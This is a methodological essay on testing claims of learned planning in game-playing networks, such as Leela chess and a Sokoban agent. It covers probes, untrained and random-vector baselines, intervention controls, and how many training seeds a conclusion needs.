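Jenner and colleagues trained a probe to name the square on which Leela's side will land two turns ahead, counting the opponent's reply as a turn. In the puzzle from the first section, this is h4, where the rook gives checkmate. The probe receives the landing square of the first move, t₁, and gives each square y a probability of being the landing square of the third move, t₃:

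P(t₃ = y | t₁) = exp(s_y) / Σ_z exp(s_z), where s_y = h_yᵀ Uᵀ V h_t₁ + c

Here h_y is the list of 768 activations on square y after a chosen layer, and h_t₁ is the same list for the first-move square. The learned matrices U and V each reduce such a list to 32 numbers. The score s_y is high when the 32 numbers for y match those for t₁. The sum runs over all 64 squares. As written, the constant c is the same for every square, so it cancels out. This form is called bilinear because the score is linear in each list separately. Jenner and colleagues modelled it on one of Leela's attention heads, which move information between squares.

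The probes were trained on 70 per cent of about 22,500 puzzles and tested on the rest. Their accuracy mostly rose through the network and peaked at 92 ± 1 per cent after layer 12. On a randomly initialised copy of Leela, the same kind of probe reached 15 ± 2 per cent. The error ranges combine the variation between five probe training runs with the uncertainty from a finite test set.

Guessing evenly among 64 squares would succeed 1.6 per cent of the time, so the untrained copy did nearly ten times better than chance. There are several likely reasons:

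- The probe receives t₁, which is the correct first move in every puzzle. An untrained network couldn't have found that move, so the probe starts with part of the solution.
- Random layers don't erase the input. The activations still reflect which piece stands on a square, and Leela's input also includes, for every square, which others a piece could reach from it in one move. The probe can use this to learn that some squares are more plausible after t₁ than others.
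- Third moves in winning puzzles aren't spread evenly over the board. Many of them probably land near the enemy king or on a valuable piece.

A player who narrowed the choice to six or seven equally likely squares and guessed would also be right about 15 per cent of the time. A study that compared its probe only with chance could have reported this accuracy as a striking discovery, even though the network had never learned chess.

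The 77-point gap shows that training made the third move much easier to read. The probe's size is unlikely to explain the gap. U and V contain 49,152 weights, about three for every training puzzle, but the probe on the untrained copy is just as large and still fails on most new puzzles. Jenner and colleagues found that changing the number of rows in U and V made little difference, so a much smaller probe might have given an even cleaner result.

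The gap does not show that Leela uses this information or that it found the move by looking ahead, since a stored pattern would also let a probe read h4. A probe on hand-made features, given the same t₁, would show how much ordinary chess knowledge can explain. A score of 80 per cent would leave much less for look-ahead to explain than a score of 30 per cent.

Because the probe receives t₁ as an input, high accuracy at an early layer would not mean that the layer contained the whole line of play. At layer 3, for example, Leela may not yet have computed its first move, but the probe is given that move anyway. A fairer test of early layers would predict both squares from the activations, or give the probe a first move decoded from the same layer.

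The choice of puzzles also matters. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 and kept only those in which Leela gave at least 50 per cent probability to each of its own side's moves in the solution. A weaker network also had to give each of these moves no more than 10 per cent, but the opponent's reply at least 50 per cent. Requiring Leela to succeed is reasonable, because there is no reason to expect a network that misses the solution to represent it. But the 92 per cent applies only to the 2.5 per cent of puzzles that passed, and is weak evidence of how often Leela represents future moves in ordinary play.

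The selected puzzles are also less varied than the original set. In 83 per cent of them the opponent replies on the square where the first move landed, usually by capturing a sacrificed piece, compared with 47 per cent before filtering. If the probe were right on all of these same-square puzzles, it would need only about 53 per cent accuracy on the others to reach 92 per cent overall. Jenner and colleagues reported the two groups separately and found weaker results where the squares differ. A researcher could also include puzzles that Leela gets wrong and probe for the move Leela would play two turns later, so that the label depends on what Leela does and not on whether it is right.

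### Future directions in Sokoban

The Sokoban probes of Bush and colleagues predict two directions for each square, one for the agent's next step onto it and one for the next box push off it. "Never" is the correct answer for about 80 per cent of squares in the movement task and 90 per cent in the box task, judging by the precision and recall that they report. Accuracy is misleading when one answer is so common. Suppose that there are 1,000 squares, of which 900 are "never" and 25 belong to each of the four directions:

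| Probe | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always predicts "never" | 90.0% | 0.19 |
| Finds 23 of 25 in each direction, with 35 false alarms for each | 85.2% | 0.63 |
| Finds 20 of 25 in each direction, with 10 false alarms for each | 94.0% | 0.78 |

Measured by accuracy, a probe that has learned nothing and always answers "never" beats one that finds nearly every future move. Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for the five answers. The F1 for each answer is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision (the share of the probe's predictions of that answer that are right) and R is recall (the share of true cases that the probe finds), so it is high only if both are high. The always-"never" probe has an F1 of 0.95 on "never" and 0 on the other four answers, which gives a macro F1 of 0.19. This is a better floor than zero for this task, and the floor changes with the number of answers and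 their frequencies.

The simplest probes that Bush and colleagues used read the 32 activations on one square. With five possible answers, this makes 160 parameters. Larger probes read a 3 × 3 patch and have 1,440. The baseline probes read the raw board in place of the activations, with seven numbers per square for the seven things that a square can contain. These macro F1 scores are averages of the per-answer scores in the paper's appendix, which are themselves averages over five probe seeds:

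| Quantity and probe size | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Raw board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's movement, one square | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Agent's movement, 3 × 3 squares | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Box pushes, one square | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Box pushes, 3 × 3 squares | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.52 |

Memorisation is not a serious worry here, because the probes have as few as 160 parameters and the training set has about 107,000 boards, or 6.8 million labelled squares. These squares are far from independent, since an average episode contributes about 35 boards that each differ from the last by a single step. A random split would therefore put near-copies of the test boards in the training set, with almost identical labels. Bush and colleagues avoided this by taking the training and test boards from different levels. Repeating the training with five seeds adds little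 reassurance, because linear probes of this kind have essentially one best solution for a given dataset. Different starting points should lead to almost the same probe, and the reported standard deviations are mostly below 0.001.

The baseline is the weak point of the comparison. A probe given the contents of one square has only seven possible inputs, so it has no information about where the walls, the targets or the agent are unless they are on that square. For both quantities, the one-square baseline never predicts up, down or left, and its predictions of "right" have exactly the same precision, 27 per cent. Both baselines probably predict "right" wherever there is a box and "never" elsewhere, which is little more than detecting a box and guessing one of four directions. Their precision would then match because the agent can step onto a box's square only by pushing the box off it in the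 same direction, so the two labels agree there.

Widening the view to 3 × 3 squares doubled the baseline's score but barely changed the scores on activations. In the third layer, the gap for the agent's movement shrank from 0.63 to 0.43. Bush and colleagues extended the comparison to 7 × 7 squares and again found that the baseline gained much more. They reasonably conclude that the agent stores information about a square at that square's position. The baseline's gains also show that part of the original gap came from its narrow view.

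An untrained DRC would be a stronger baseline for the one-square probe than the raw board. Information can travel nine squares per move, so after one move the activations on any square of an 8 × 8 board can depend on every other square. The untrained weights mix this information randomly, but they still give the probe 32 summaries of the surroundings instead of seven facts about one square. The DRC's memory of earlier boards might also reveal where the agent has been heading. The probe baselines in Bush and colleagues' appendix all use the raw board. Their closest substitute for an untrained network is a set of early checkpoints, but those networks had already learned from a million or more steps of play.

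In one appendix experiment, both the probes and the raw-board baseline had access to the whole board. Bush and colleagues trained probes with 10,240 parameters to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead from all the activations in a layer. These probes only slightly outperformed the baseline, which Bush and colleagues took as evidence against the hypothesis that the agent stores a numbered list of future actions. This shows that the method can produce a negative result and that not everything about the future is easy to read. But the experiment changed both the task and the baseline, so the small gap could mean either that the agent doesn't store actions by time step or that a whole-board baseline is harder to beat. Testing the square-by-square labels against a whole-board baseline would help separate these explanations.

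### Plausible results from networks that learned nothing

Work on other methods also shows why untrained baselines are useful. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-imaging experiment in which researchers showed a dead salmon photographs of people, and a standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to human emotions. The paper describes a similar test on BERT, a language model, with all its weights replaced by random ones. A simple probe on its activations for 300 film reviews could predict better than chance whether a review was positive. Some individual directions in the activations also correlated with sentiment at the usual threshold for significance, though correcting for the number of directions tested would remove those correlations. The paper points out a harder problem, which is that an effect can be large compared with chance but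 not compared with a random network. The 15 per cent from untrained Leela would similarly look impressive if it were compared only with chance.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn to rebuild a model's activations from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers often score these features automatically by having a language model describe what each one responds to and then testing whether the description predicts where the feature is active. In language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the scores were often similar for trained and randomised versions, especially among the larger models. The scores were much lower when every occurrence of a word received new random input numbers, so the randomised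 models had probably just passed on regularities already in the text.

A more specific measure did separate the networks. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, while in randomised models they mostly stayed tied to one word or a few. Heap and colleagues conclude only that a high average score is not enough to show that sparse autoencoders find something real in trained models. They also note that Karvonen and colleagues found a clear advantage for trained networks in chess. They suggest that meaningful concepts in language tend to be rare, which suits sparse autoencoders even in a random network, whereas a useful chess concept such as a fork need not be rare. The failure on text may therefore not carry over to board games. A probe for a future move is also a harder test than whether a feature can be described, because it has a definite right answer.

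*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that many of the improvements proposed so far, such as smaller probes and random baselines, are statistical checks that researchers have introduced one method at a time. This is its answer to the objection that these faults belong to particular methods and that better methods will remove them. The answer seems right for probes. The chess result is convincing as a finding about readability because Jenner and colleagues ran the untrained baseline, and a more sophisticated probe without that baseline would have been less convincing.

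"Untrained" can also mean several things. Heap and colleagues compared models at initialisation with models whose weights they redrew at random to match the mean and variance of the trained weights. The redrawn models behaved more like the trained ones, perhaps because training changes the typical size of the weights and therefore how strongly signals pass through the layers. That difference in weight size alone may make a newly initialised network too easy a baseline to beat.

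A researcher can also randomise only part of a network. If she kept the first six layers of Leela and randomised the weights of the next six, a probe that still did well after layer 12 would be using information that those first layers had already made available. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests rotating all the activations at random. This would not help with the probes described here, because a linear or bilinear probe can rotate its own weights to match and reach the same best score. Random rotation is more useful for testing claims about individual units.

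For the DRC, the missing baseline would take little compute. The researcher should record the trained agent's games, because an untrained agent wanders and its games would have different labels. She should then feed the same boards in order to about 20 untrained copies, with weights redrawn randomly at their trained scale, and train one-square probes on each copy to predict what the trained agent did next. If the trained network beats all 20, the p-value is 1/21, just under 0.05, because each of 21 equally random networks has a 1 in 21 chance of scoring highest. The size of the gap matters more than the p-value. If the copies scored around 0.3 in the movement task, that would support the view that training accounts for most of the trained agent's 0.85. If they scored 0.7, most of its advantage over the one-square board probe would come from access to the rest of the board.

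## Controls for interventions on a suspected plan

Interventions test whether a network uses the information that a probe finds in its activations. But damaging the activations would also change the behaviour of a network that used only heuristics, so a change in behaviour supports a claim of planning only if other, equally disruptive interventions do not have the same effect.

The effect of an intervention depends heavily on its size. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) describes steering a network's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations. A random vector as long as the paper's "anger minus calm" vector left GPT-2-XL's text looking much the same, but one ten times as long visibly changed it. The kind of vector also matters, because a vector derived from random text disrupted the output at roughly the original length, while a purely random one did not.

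### Four kinds of control

| Control | Example in Sokoban | What it suggests if it works as well as the real intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction of equal size | Add random vectors to the same squares | Disruption explains the effect |
| Right direction, wrong place | Add the vector for "never" to squares on neither route | The effect doesn't depend on which squares the vector marks |
| Wrong concept, right place | Add the vector for the opposite direction to the same square | Many meaningful vectors have this effect |
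| Same change to many components | Disable an equal or larger number of other units | The amount of change matters more than its content |

Random directions are the most common control and often the easiest to beat. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compares vectors of equal length in two language models. In Llama, the vector for the intended task had an effect of 0.82 on a normalised scale, while four comparison vectors had effects between −0.32 and 0.09. In Qwen, the intended vector had an effect of 0.54 and a random one only 0.18, but three structured comparison vectors had effects between 0.61 and 0.67. With only the random control, the effect in Qwen would have wrongly appeared specific to the intended task.

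A researcher can also choose a control that disrupts the model as much as the real intervention does. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) uses three kinds of control vector: random vectors of equal length, vectors extracted in the usual way from examples with shuffled labels, and vectors that disturb the model's output on unrelated prompts by the same amount as the real vectors. The real vectors shifted behaviour in the intended direction by 0.124 on average, while all three controls produced shifts near zero. The third control is the most convincing because it directly addresses the objection that the real vectors are simply more disruptive. In Sokoban, the equivalent would be random vectors that lower the solve rate on ordinary levels by as much as the planning vectors do.

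### Steering the Sokoban agent

Bush and colleagues built two sets of levels to test whether they could make the DRC choose a longer route than it normally would. In the agent-route levels, the agent can take a short or a long route to the area with the boxes and targets. In the box-route levels, three boxes stand next to targets, and the fourth can be pushed to its target by a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent chooses the short route in both sets.

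At every step, the intervention adds the probe's vector for "never" to all the squares on the short route. It also adds the vector for the appropriate direction to one square, either the first square of the long route or the box's starting square, until the agent steps onto that square or pushes the box off it. An attempt succeeds only if the agent then solves the level by the long route, so an agent too damaged to play counts as a failure.

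Bush and colleagues designed 25 levels of each type and made eight versions of each by reflection and rotation, for 200 levels per type. They ran the test with vectors from five trained probes and from five randomly initialised ones, scaled to a similar length. The table gives the mean success rates, with one standard deviation over the five probes.

| Layer | Agent route, trained | Agent route, random | Box route, trained | Box route, random |
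|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 ± 0.5% | 33.7 ± 32.7% | 56.2 ± 1.4% | 31.5 ± 13.9% |
| 2 | 90.1 ± 1.9% | 29.8 ± 36.8% | 72.7 ± 1.1% | 30.9 ± 25.8% |
| 3 | 98.8 ± 0.0% | 27.8 ± 37.9% | 80.6 ± 2.4% | 4.1 ± 5.4% |

The trained vectors have a higher average success rate everywhere, but the random ones do surprisingly well. In the agent-route levels at layer 3, the standard deviation of the random vectors' success rates is larger than their mean. Since no success rate can be negative, at least one random probe must have scored far above that mean.

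The mean and standard deviation of the five success rates are enough to calculate a lower bound on the highest rate. Let M be the highest rate, m the mean and s the standard deviation. Every rate x lies between 0 and M, so x² ≤ M·x. Averaging over the five rates gives m² + s² ≤ M·m, so M ≥ m + s²/m. With m = 27.8 and s = 37.9, M is at least 79 per cent. If Bush and colleagues calculated the standard deviation by dividing by four instead of five, as is usual for samples, M is at least 69 per cent. With either formula, at least one random probe made the agent take the long route in more than two-thirds of levels.

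The published mean and spread don't show whether this was a single odd case. Success rates of 0, 0, 12, 37 and 90 per cent would produce them, and two rates of about 69 per cent with three close to zero would produce nearly the same values. One unusual vector could explain the first set, but the second would suggest that a large share of random vectors work.

The strongest result in the table is for box routes at layer 3. The five random probes averaged 4.1 per cent with a standard deviation of 5.4, so none can have exceeded 15 per cent, while the trained probes averaged 80.6. At layer 1, the best random probe may have come close to the trained average of 56.2 per cent.

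### Why random vectors might work

A random vector could succeed by making the short route unusable. The intervention changes every square on that route at every step, but only one square on the long route. If later layers no longer process the altered squares as open floor, the agent may take the long route, which is the only alternative in these levels. As with the ResNet, this would not require a plan.

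The vector for "never" may also work partly by simple blocking. When Bush and colleagues left the short route alone and added only the directional vectors, success fell in both types of level, and much more in the agent-route levels. They infer that the agent plans its own path mainly by avoiding certain squares. But simple blocking could also explain this result, so the high success rates on agent routes are weaker evidence of a plan than they seem.

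The box-route result depends less on blocking, but it has another possible explanation. The directional vector is applied to the box's starting square and may control only the next push. Once the box has moved, the long route may be the natural way to finish, and the agent could choose it only then. Bush and colleagues show examples in which probes decode the longer route after four steps. A more convincing test would decode the plan in all 200 levels before the agent moves and check whether the later part of the route has changed along with the first push.

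Some random vectors may also succeed because they resemble the learned ones. Each square has only 32 activations per layer, so the cosine between a random vector and a fixed direction has a standard deviation of 1/√32, or about 0.18. About one random vector in six therefore has at least 18 per cent of its length along the learned direction. In a language model with 4,096 activations per position, the standard deviation is under 0.02. The researcher can remove this overlap by subtracting each random vector's component along the learned direction and rescaling what remains. If the vectors still work, the overlap does not explain their success.

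Bush and colleagues also varied the strength of the intervention and found that success fell when it was too weak or too strong. They attribute the fall at high strength to activations unlike those the network normally produces. The fall is some evidence that damage isn't the full explanation, since if it were, more damage should have brought more success. But moderate damage to the activations for the short route might still turn the agent away from it, while severe damage stops the agent from solving the level at all. Running the wrong-place control at each strength would help separate these possibilities.

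### Levels, designs and random draws

The 200 levels of each type are not 200 independent tests, because each layout appears in eight versions. The DRC's weights are not symmetrical, so it may treat a level and its mirror image differently. But if a peculiarity of the layout makes it possible to steer the agent in one version, the other seven probably share that peculiarity.

The effective number of independent levels is about 200/(1 + 7ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of versions of the same design. If ρ is 0.5, the 200 levels are equivalent to about 44 independent ones, and the standard error for a success rate of 56 per cent rises from 3.5 points to 7.5. The ± 1.4 in the table doesn't include this uncertainty, because it measures only the variation between five probes trained on the same data. The researcher should estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole designs,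 keeping each design's eight versions together.

Reporting the number of successes for each design would help with this and also expose errors. For example, the layer 3 result of 98.8 ± 0.0 per cent can't be right for five runs on 200 levels. Each run's success rate must be a multiple of 0.5, so five identical runs couldn't average 98.8, and a mixture of 98.5 and 99.0 would have a visible spread. Perhaps some levels were missing from the count, or the table contains a small mistake. Either would make little difference to the comparison with random vectors.

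Five random draws are also too few when the results vary this much. If the learned vector were no better than a random one, it would still beat all five by luck one time in six. With 99 random draws, the chance would be one in 100. Each draw needs only another 200 short games, so the extra computation is modest. The report should show every result as a dot, since a mean and a standard deviation describe such an uneven distribution poorly.

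Five random draws of the controls can be enough when the result changes little between draws. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) reports both the range and the spread across five sets of random controls, and its main effect stayed between 4.84 and 5.06. *How Far Can You Steer?* used 20 random directions per comparison but still treats the top of their distribution as descriptive, not as a calibrated significance test.

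### Helping the agent instead of hindering it

In another experiment, Bush and colleagues tried to make the agent play better. They built 200 levels, again from 25 designs, in which a box and a target stand at the entrance to a corridor. If the agent pushes the box straight onto the target, the box blocks the corridor and the agent can't reach another box at the far end. The agent fails all of these levels by default but solves most of them when given thinking steps.

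The interventions added a vector for the agent stepping into the corridor (agent-only), a vector for pushing the box out of the way (box-only), or both. They could make the agent solve levels it would otherwise fail, and damage to the network is less likely to explain this than to explain a change of route. Damage could still be the cause, because the agent needs only a little more time to solve these levels. A disturbance that makes it hesitate for two or three steps could have the same effect as thinking steps. Recording how long the agent waits before its first push would test this.

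At layer 2, the agent-only vectors were highly successful, but the box-only vectors did no better than random ones, even though probes on single squares predict future box pushes most accurately at that layer. Bush and colleagues suggest that the agent detects conflicts between its plans at or just after layer 2 and revises its box routes at layer 3, where the box-only vectors worked much better. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, so it needs a separate test. The comparison with random vectors does show that a layer can contain readable information about a plan without being a good place to change it.

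*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* uses ordinary hard levels instead of hand-made ones, with a more precise intervention. It changes the activations h only as far as necessary to raise the probe's score to a chosen value α:

h′ = h + p · max(0, α − p·h) / ‖p‖²

Here p is the probe's vector for the desired direction. The method also sets the scores for the other answers to zero. It changed a box's direction as intended in 49.3 per cent of cases, but the agent's direction in only 7.1 per cent. High values of α made the agent act randomly. The low figure for the agent is another reason to be cautious about steering the agent's route, although the two studies used different networks and measures.

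The paper also reports a best-case success rate of 82.5 per cent for boxes, counting a success if any of three alternative directions works. A random control would also need three attempts for a fair comparison. If each random vector had an independent 20 per cent chance of working, at least one of the three would work 49 per cent of the time.

### Matching the number of components

Interventions that remove information need a control for how much they remove. Taufeeque and colleagues sorted the 96 channels of a DRC (32 per layer, each with one activation per square) into 59 that seemed to store future paths and 37 that did not. They erased what the channels had carried over from the previous step and recomputed their activations from the current board. This stops a channel from carrying a plan from one step to the next but keeps its activations closer to normal than setting them to zero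 would.

Erasing the 59 path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6 ± 2.8 per cent, compared with 10.5 ± 1.9 per cent for the other 37 channels. To control for the number of channels, Taufeeque and colleagues also erased a random 37 of the path channels, which lowered the solve rate by 41.3 ± 2.4 per cent. This is still about four times the drop from erasing the other 37, so the number of channels explains less than half of the original difference.

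This shows that the path channels hold information the agent needs from one step to the next. It's weaker evidence that the information is a plan, because Taufeeque and colleagues describe the other channels as holding mostly short-term information, which the agent can recompute from the board. A stricter control would compare the path channels with other channels that carry as much information between steps.

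### Patching and ablation in Leela

Jenner and colleagues build one control into the choice of corrupted positions. For each puzzle, they generate a few hundred variants by adding or removing a pawn or by moving another piece. They keep a variant only if Leela's probability for the original best move falls below 10 per cent and a much weaker network's log odds for that move fall by no more than 0.2. They also discard variants that greatly improve the player's position, since these may offer a better move. They then pick the remaining variant that changes the weaker network's output least. This excludes simple reasons for the change of move, but only those that the weaker network can recognise.

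They then patch one square at a time. In the early layers, the square that differs between the two positions matters most, and in the late layers, the landing square of the first move does. Both results are expected, because the difference enters the network at the first of these squares and Leela computes its move from the second. In the middle layers, the landing square of the third move (h4 in the rook puzzle) becomes important. Patching it after layer 10 lowers the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 ± 0.04 on average.

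If Leela had given the move a 50 per cent probability, its odds were 1 to 1. A fall of 1.88 in log odds multiplies the odds by e^(−1.88), or about 0.15, which lowers the probability to 0.15/1.15, or 13 per cent.

Jenner and colleagues compare the effect at the third-move square with the effects at 61 other squares. They take the largest of those 61 effects in each puzzle and average over puzzles, which gives 0.55 ± 0.01. This is a demanding wrong-place control because any of the 61 squares can set the baseline in a given puzzle. An average over the squares would have been much easier to beat. The result shows that the third-move square is unusually important, but a stored pattern involving that square could also make it important.

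Jenner and colleagues next looked at how information leaves the square. They patched each of Leela's 360 attention heads in turn and found one in layer 12 with a much larger effect than the rest. A head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 attention entries, each controlling how much information one square receives from another. In 29.8 per cent of puzzles, this head's largest entry carries information from the third-move square to the first-move square. Setting only this entry to zero lowers the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of puzzles. Setting the other 4,095 to zero together has a much smaller effect.

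Removing the other 4,095 entries is a good control for the amount of change. Each square's incoming attention weights add up to 1, so the whole head has a total weight of 64, and a single entry can account for at most 1. The control therefore removes at least 63 times as much attention weight, yet it does less harm than removing the single entry. However, in the 17 per cent of puzzles where the first two moves land on different squares, removing the 4,095 entries has the larger effect. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the head may have another function in those puzzles.

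Their test of the consequences of the third move combines two controls. Leela has attention heads that follow the legal moves of a particular piece, including 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If the third move is a rook move to h4, they block information from flowing through the rook heads from h4 to any square except the one the rook came from. Leela can still represent the move itself but should be less able to compute what the rook does on h4. They use only puzzles whose solutions continue beyond the third move, so that there are still consequences to compute.

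The log odds fall by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of these puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces on the same square has little effect, and so does blocking a random square. The comparison with other pieces is more informative, since a random square is often irrelevant to the position. A better wrong-place control would be a square that the same rook could reach with a check or a capture but that is not part of the solution. If blocking that square lowered the log odds as much, the heads would probably be tracking the rook's possible moves in general.

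These chess experiments measure how much worse Leela gets at finding the correct move, while the Sokoban experiments test a prediction of what the agent will do instead. A similar chess test would use two versions of a position that differ in the best third move and, as a result, in the best first move. Copying the activations on the third-move squares from one version to the other should raise the probability of the first move that is best in the version they came from. If the probability spread over many moves instead, damage to the network's computation would be the better explanation.

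## Training seeds and kinds of replication

Bush et al. and Jenner et al. each drew their main conclusions from a single trained network. If their tests are sound, one network is enough to show that learned planning or look-ahead is possible. Estimating how often the same training produces it requires training more networks, because a network with different initial weights might learn another way to play. Other kinds of repetition can't provide this estimate, though they are easily mistaken for training more networks.

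### What a seed changes

A study of planning uses random seeds in training and at other stages, and the spread of results across seeds means something different at each stage.

| What the seed controls | What the spread across seeds measures |
|---|---|
| A probe's initial weights | Whether the probe gives a stable answer on one network |
| The sample of levels or puzzles | The uncertainty in one network's score |
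| The training of the network itself | How much networks of the same kind differ |

Bush and colleagues trained their probes with five seeds, but all on one network, so their sample is still one network. Papers sometimes call a result "stable across seeds" when only the analysis has varied. *Certified Circuits* (2026) searches image classifiers for circuits, the sets of components that perform a task. It runs the search 40 times with different seeds on 100 image classes, and the circuits overlap between runs by 97 per cent on average. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) retrains a small sparse autoencoder five times on one language model and matches 93 per cent of its features between runs. Both are useful checks on the tool, but neither shows whether a retrained network would have the same circuits or features.

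A trained agent can score differently each time it plays. *Let's Play Again* (2019) separates this variation from the variation between agents with different training seeds. A training seed covers several sources of chance. *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) varies one source at a time: initial weights, exploration, the sampling of training data, and small differences in calculations on graphics processors (GPUs). Each source alone made performance vary, although GPU differences had less effect than initial weights. A researcher who wants a new network should therefore change the initial weights, the order of the data and the exploration together.

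### How many networks a claim needs

Suppose a share p of the networks produced by a training recipe would pass a given test. The chance that n independent networks all pass is pⁿ. If all n do pass, the one-sided 95 per cent lower bound on p is the value at which pⁿ = 0.05, which is 0.05^(1/n).

| Networks tested, all of which pass | Lower bound on the share that would pass |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
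| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |

Five successes out of five are therefore compatible with a recipe that produces the effect only 55 per cent of the time. One failure lowers the bound a lot, to 34 per cent for four successes out of five and 61 per cent for nine out of ten. *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (2026) reports two successes in two trials for one of its conditions, with an approximate 95 per cent interval from 34 to 100 per cent. The formula above gives a lower bound of 22 per cent for the same result.

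These bounds hold only if the researcher counts every network trained. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, point out that papers often report only the best few of several runs. If a recipe produces an effect in half of its networks, a researcher who trains ten has a 62 per cent chance of getting at least five that show it. The researcher could then report only those five, and the resulting five successes out of five would be very weak evidence that the recipe reliably produces the effect.

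A researcher may exclude networks that never learned the task if she sets this rule in advance and limits her claim to networks that do learn it. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) checks a result on five training seeds of the language model Pythia-410m. One network never learned the task, and the other four agreed with one another. With that network excluded, the bound is 47 per cent, based on four networks.

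### Puzzles and networks are different samples

Testing one network on more puzzles makes its score more precise, but doesn't show how much other networks would differ. Suppose an intervention works on 60 per cent of 1,000 puzzles in one network. The standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/1,000), or 1.5 points. If five networks, each tested on 1,000 puzzles, average 60 per cent with a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error of that average is 10/√5, or 4.5 points. With only five networks, the 95 per cent interval extends about 12 points either side of the average. Treating the 5,000 results as independent would greatly understate the standard error, at 0.7 points.

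Testing more networks usually reduces the standard error more than testing each network on more puzzles. If the true success rates of networks have a standard deviation of 10 points, five networks with 1,000 puzzles each give a standard error of 4.5 points, while ten networks with 200 puzzles each give 3.3 with fewer than half as many puzzle runs. These figures assume a separate sample of puzzles for each network. If all the networks share the same puzzles, an unusual sample affects every score in a similar way.

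The correct procedure is to average within each network before comparing networks. *RLiD* (2026) does this for language agents that play Sokoban from images. It averages three rounds of play within each training seed, then averages over seeds, and it labels results from a single seed.

The spread between networks also includes noise from the test problems. *SAGE* (2026) retrains parts of a planning system with three seeds and tests each version on the same three sets of 50 problems. On the longest problems, the versions solved 97, 95 and 89 out of 150, a standard deviation of 2.8 percentage points. A success rate near 62 per cent on 150 independent problems has a standard error of 4.0 points, so this spread isn't clear evidence that the versions differ. The versions also share one frozen world model, so the comparison doesn't measure how much results would vary if the whole system were retrained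 with a new seed.

### How much training runs differ in performance

VIN, the suggested positive control with built-in value iteration, can be unstable when trained. In *Gated Path Planning Networks* (2018), Lee, Parisotto and colleagues compared it with a version that uses the update of an LSTM, a recurrent network that learns how much of its memory to keep at each step. They trained both designs three times on 15 × 15 mazes and measured the share of positions from which the network took a shortest path. On validation mazes, the standard deviation between runs was 0.2 to 1.5 percentage points for VIN and at most 0.2 for the gated version. *Capability Iteration Network for Robot Path Planning* (2021), which used at least five seeds per model, also found VIN more sensitive to the seed.

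At good settings, the measured spread for VIN was small, though this estimate is rough: a standard deviation of 1.5 from three runs is compatible with a true value anywhere from 0.8 to 9.4. The choice of settings mattered far more. In one type of maze, widening VIN's kernels from 3 × 3 to 11 × 11 cut its share of shortest paths from 96.7 to 23.0 per cent, and training did not converge at two other settings. A researcher who uses VIN as a positive control should check that each trained copy solves the mazes before testing it for planning.

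Reinforcement learning results can vary much more. Henderson and colleagues trained the same algorithm ten times on a simulated running task, changing only the seed, and averaged the runs in two groups of five. The two learning curves looked like those of different algorithms, and a t-test gave p = 0.0016. That p-value is hard to interpret, because ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and some splits will differ strongly by chance. But the example shows that comparing algorithms on five runs each can be badly misleading. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every deep reinforcement learning paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer.

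In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then drew smaller samples of runs to see what a typical study would have reported. Studies in the field usually use three to ten runs, but a reliable estimate of the median score across games took about 50 to 100. Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting confidence intervals and averaging the middle half of the scores, which gives a more stable result than the median. They warn that with only three runs, the usual bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the data, are too narrow.

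Training seeds that perform about equally on familiar tasks may perform differently on new ones. *LLM-guided Planar Loco-Manipulation for Quadruped Robots* (2026) reports results for a robot planner trained with three seeds. The three versions succeeded in 38, 40 and 40 of 40 direct navigation trials. On a task that differed from training, they chose the correct sequence of skills in 24, 16 and 20 of 30 trials. The standard deviation across seeds was 4 trials, and chance alone would give about 2.6, so the difference is only suggestive. This result is a reason to compare Sokoban seeds on unusual levels as well as ordinary ones.

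### Whether mechanisms recur

Networks with equal scores can work differently. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 recurrent networks to track whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones. All reached 100 per cent accuracy. The team then used activation patching on every possible set of hidden units in each network to find the smallest set that carried the answer, which required the patch to work more than 90 per cent of the time. The smallest set had two units in 10 networks, three units in 19 and four units in one.

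The test was repeated on six language models with the GPT-2-small architecture, using a task in which the model must complete a sentence with the right name. The original GPT-2 small, which many interpretability studies have examined, needed three attention heads. Five models that shared another training recipe and differed only in seed each needed two. At a stricter threshold of 95 per cent, some of those five needed two and others three. Part of this variation comes from the measure, because a pair of heads that works 94 per cent of the time fails the stricter test while one that works 96 per cent of the time passes, so the networks may differ less than the counts suggest.

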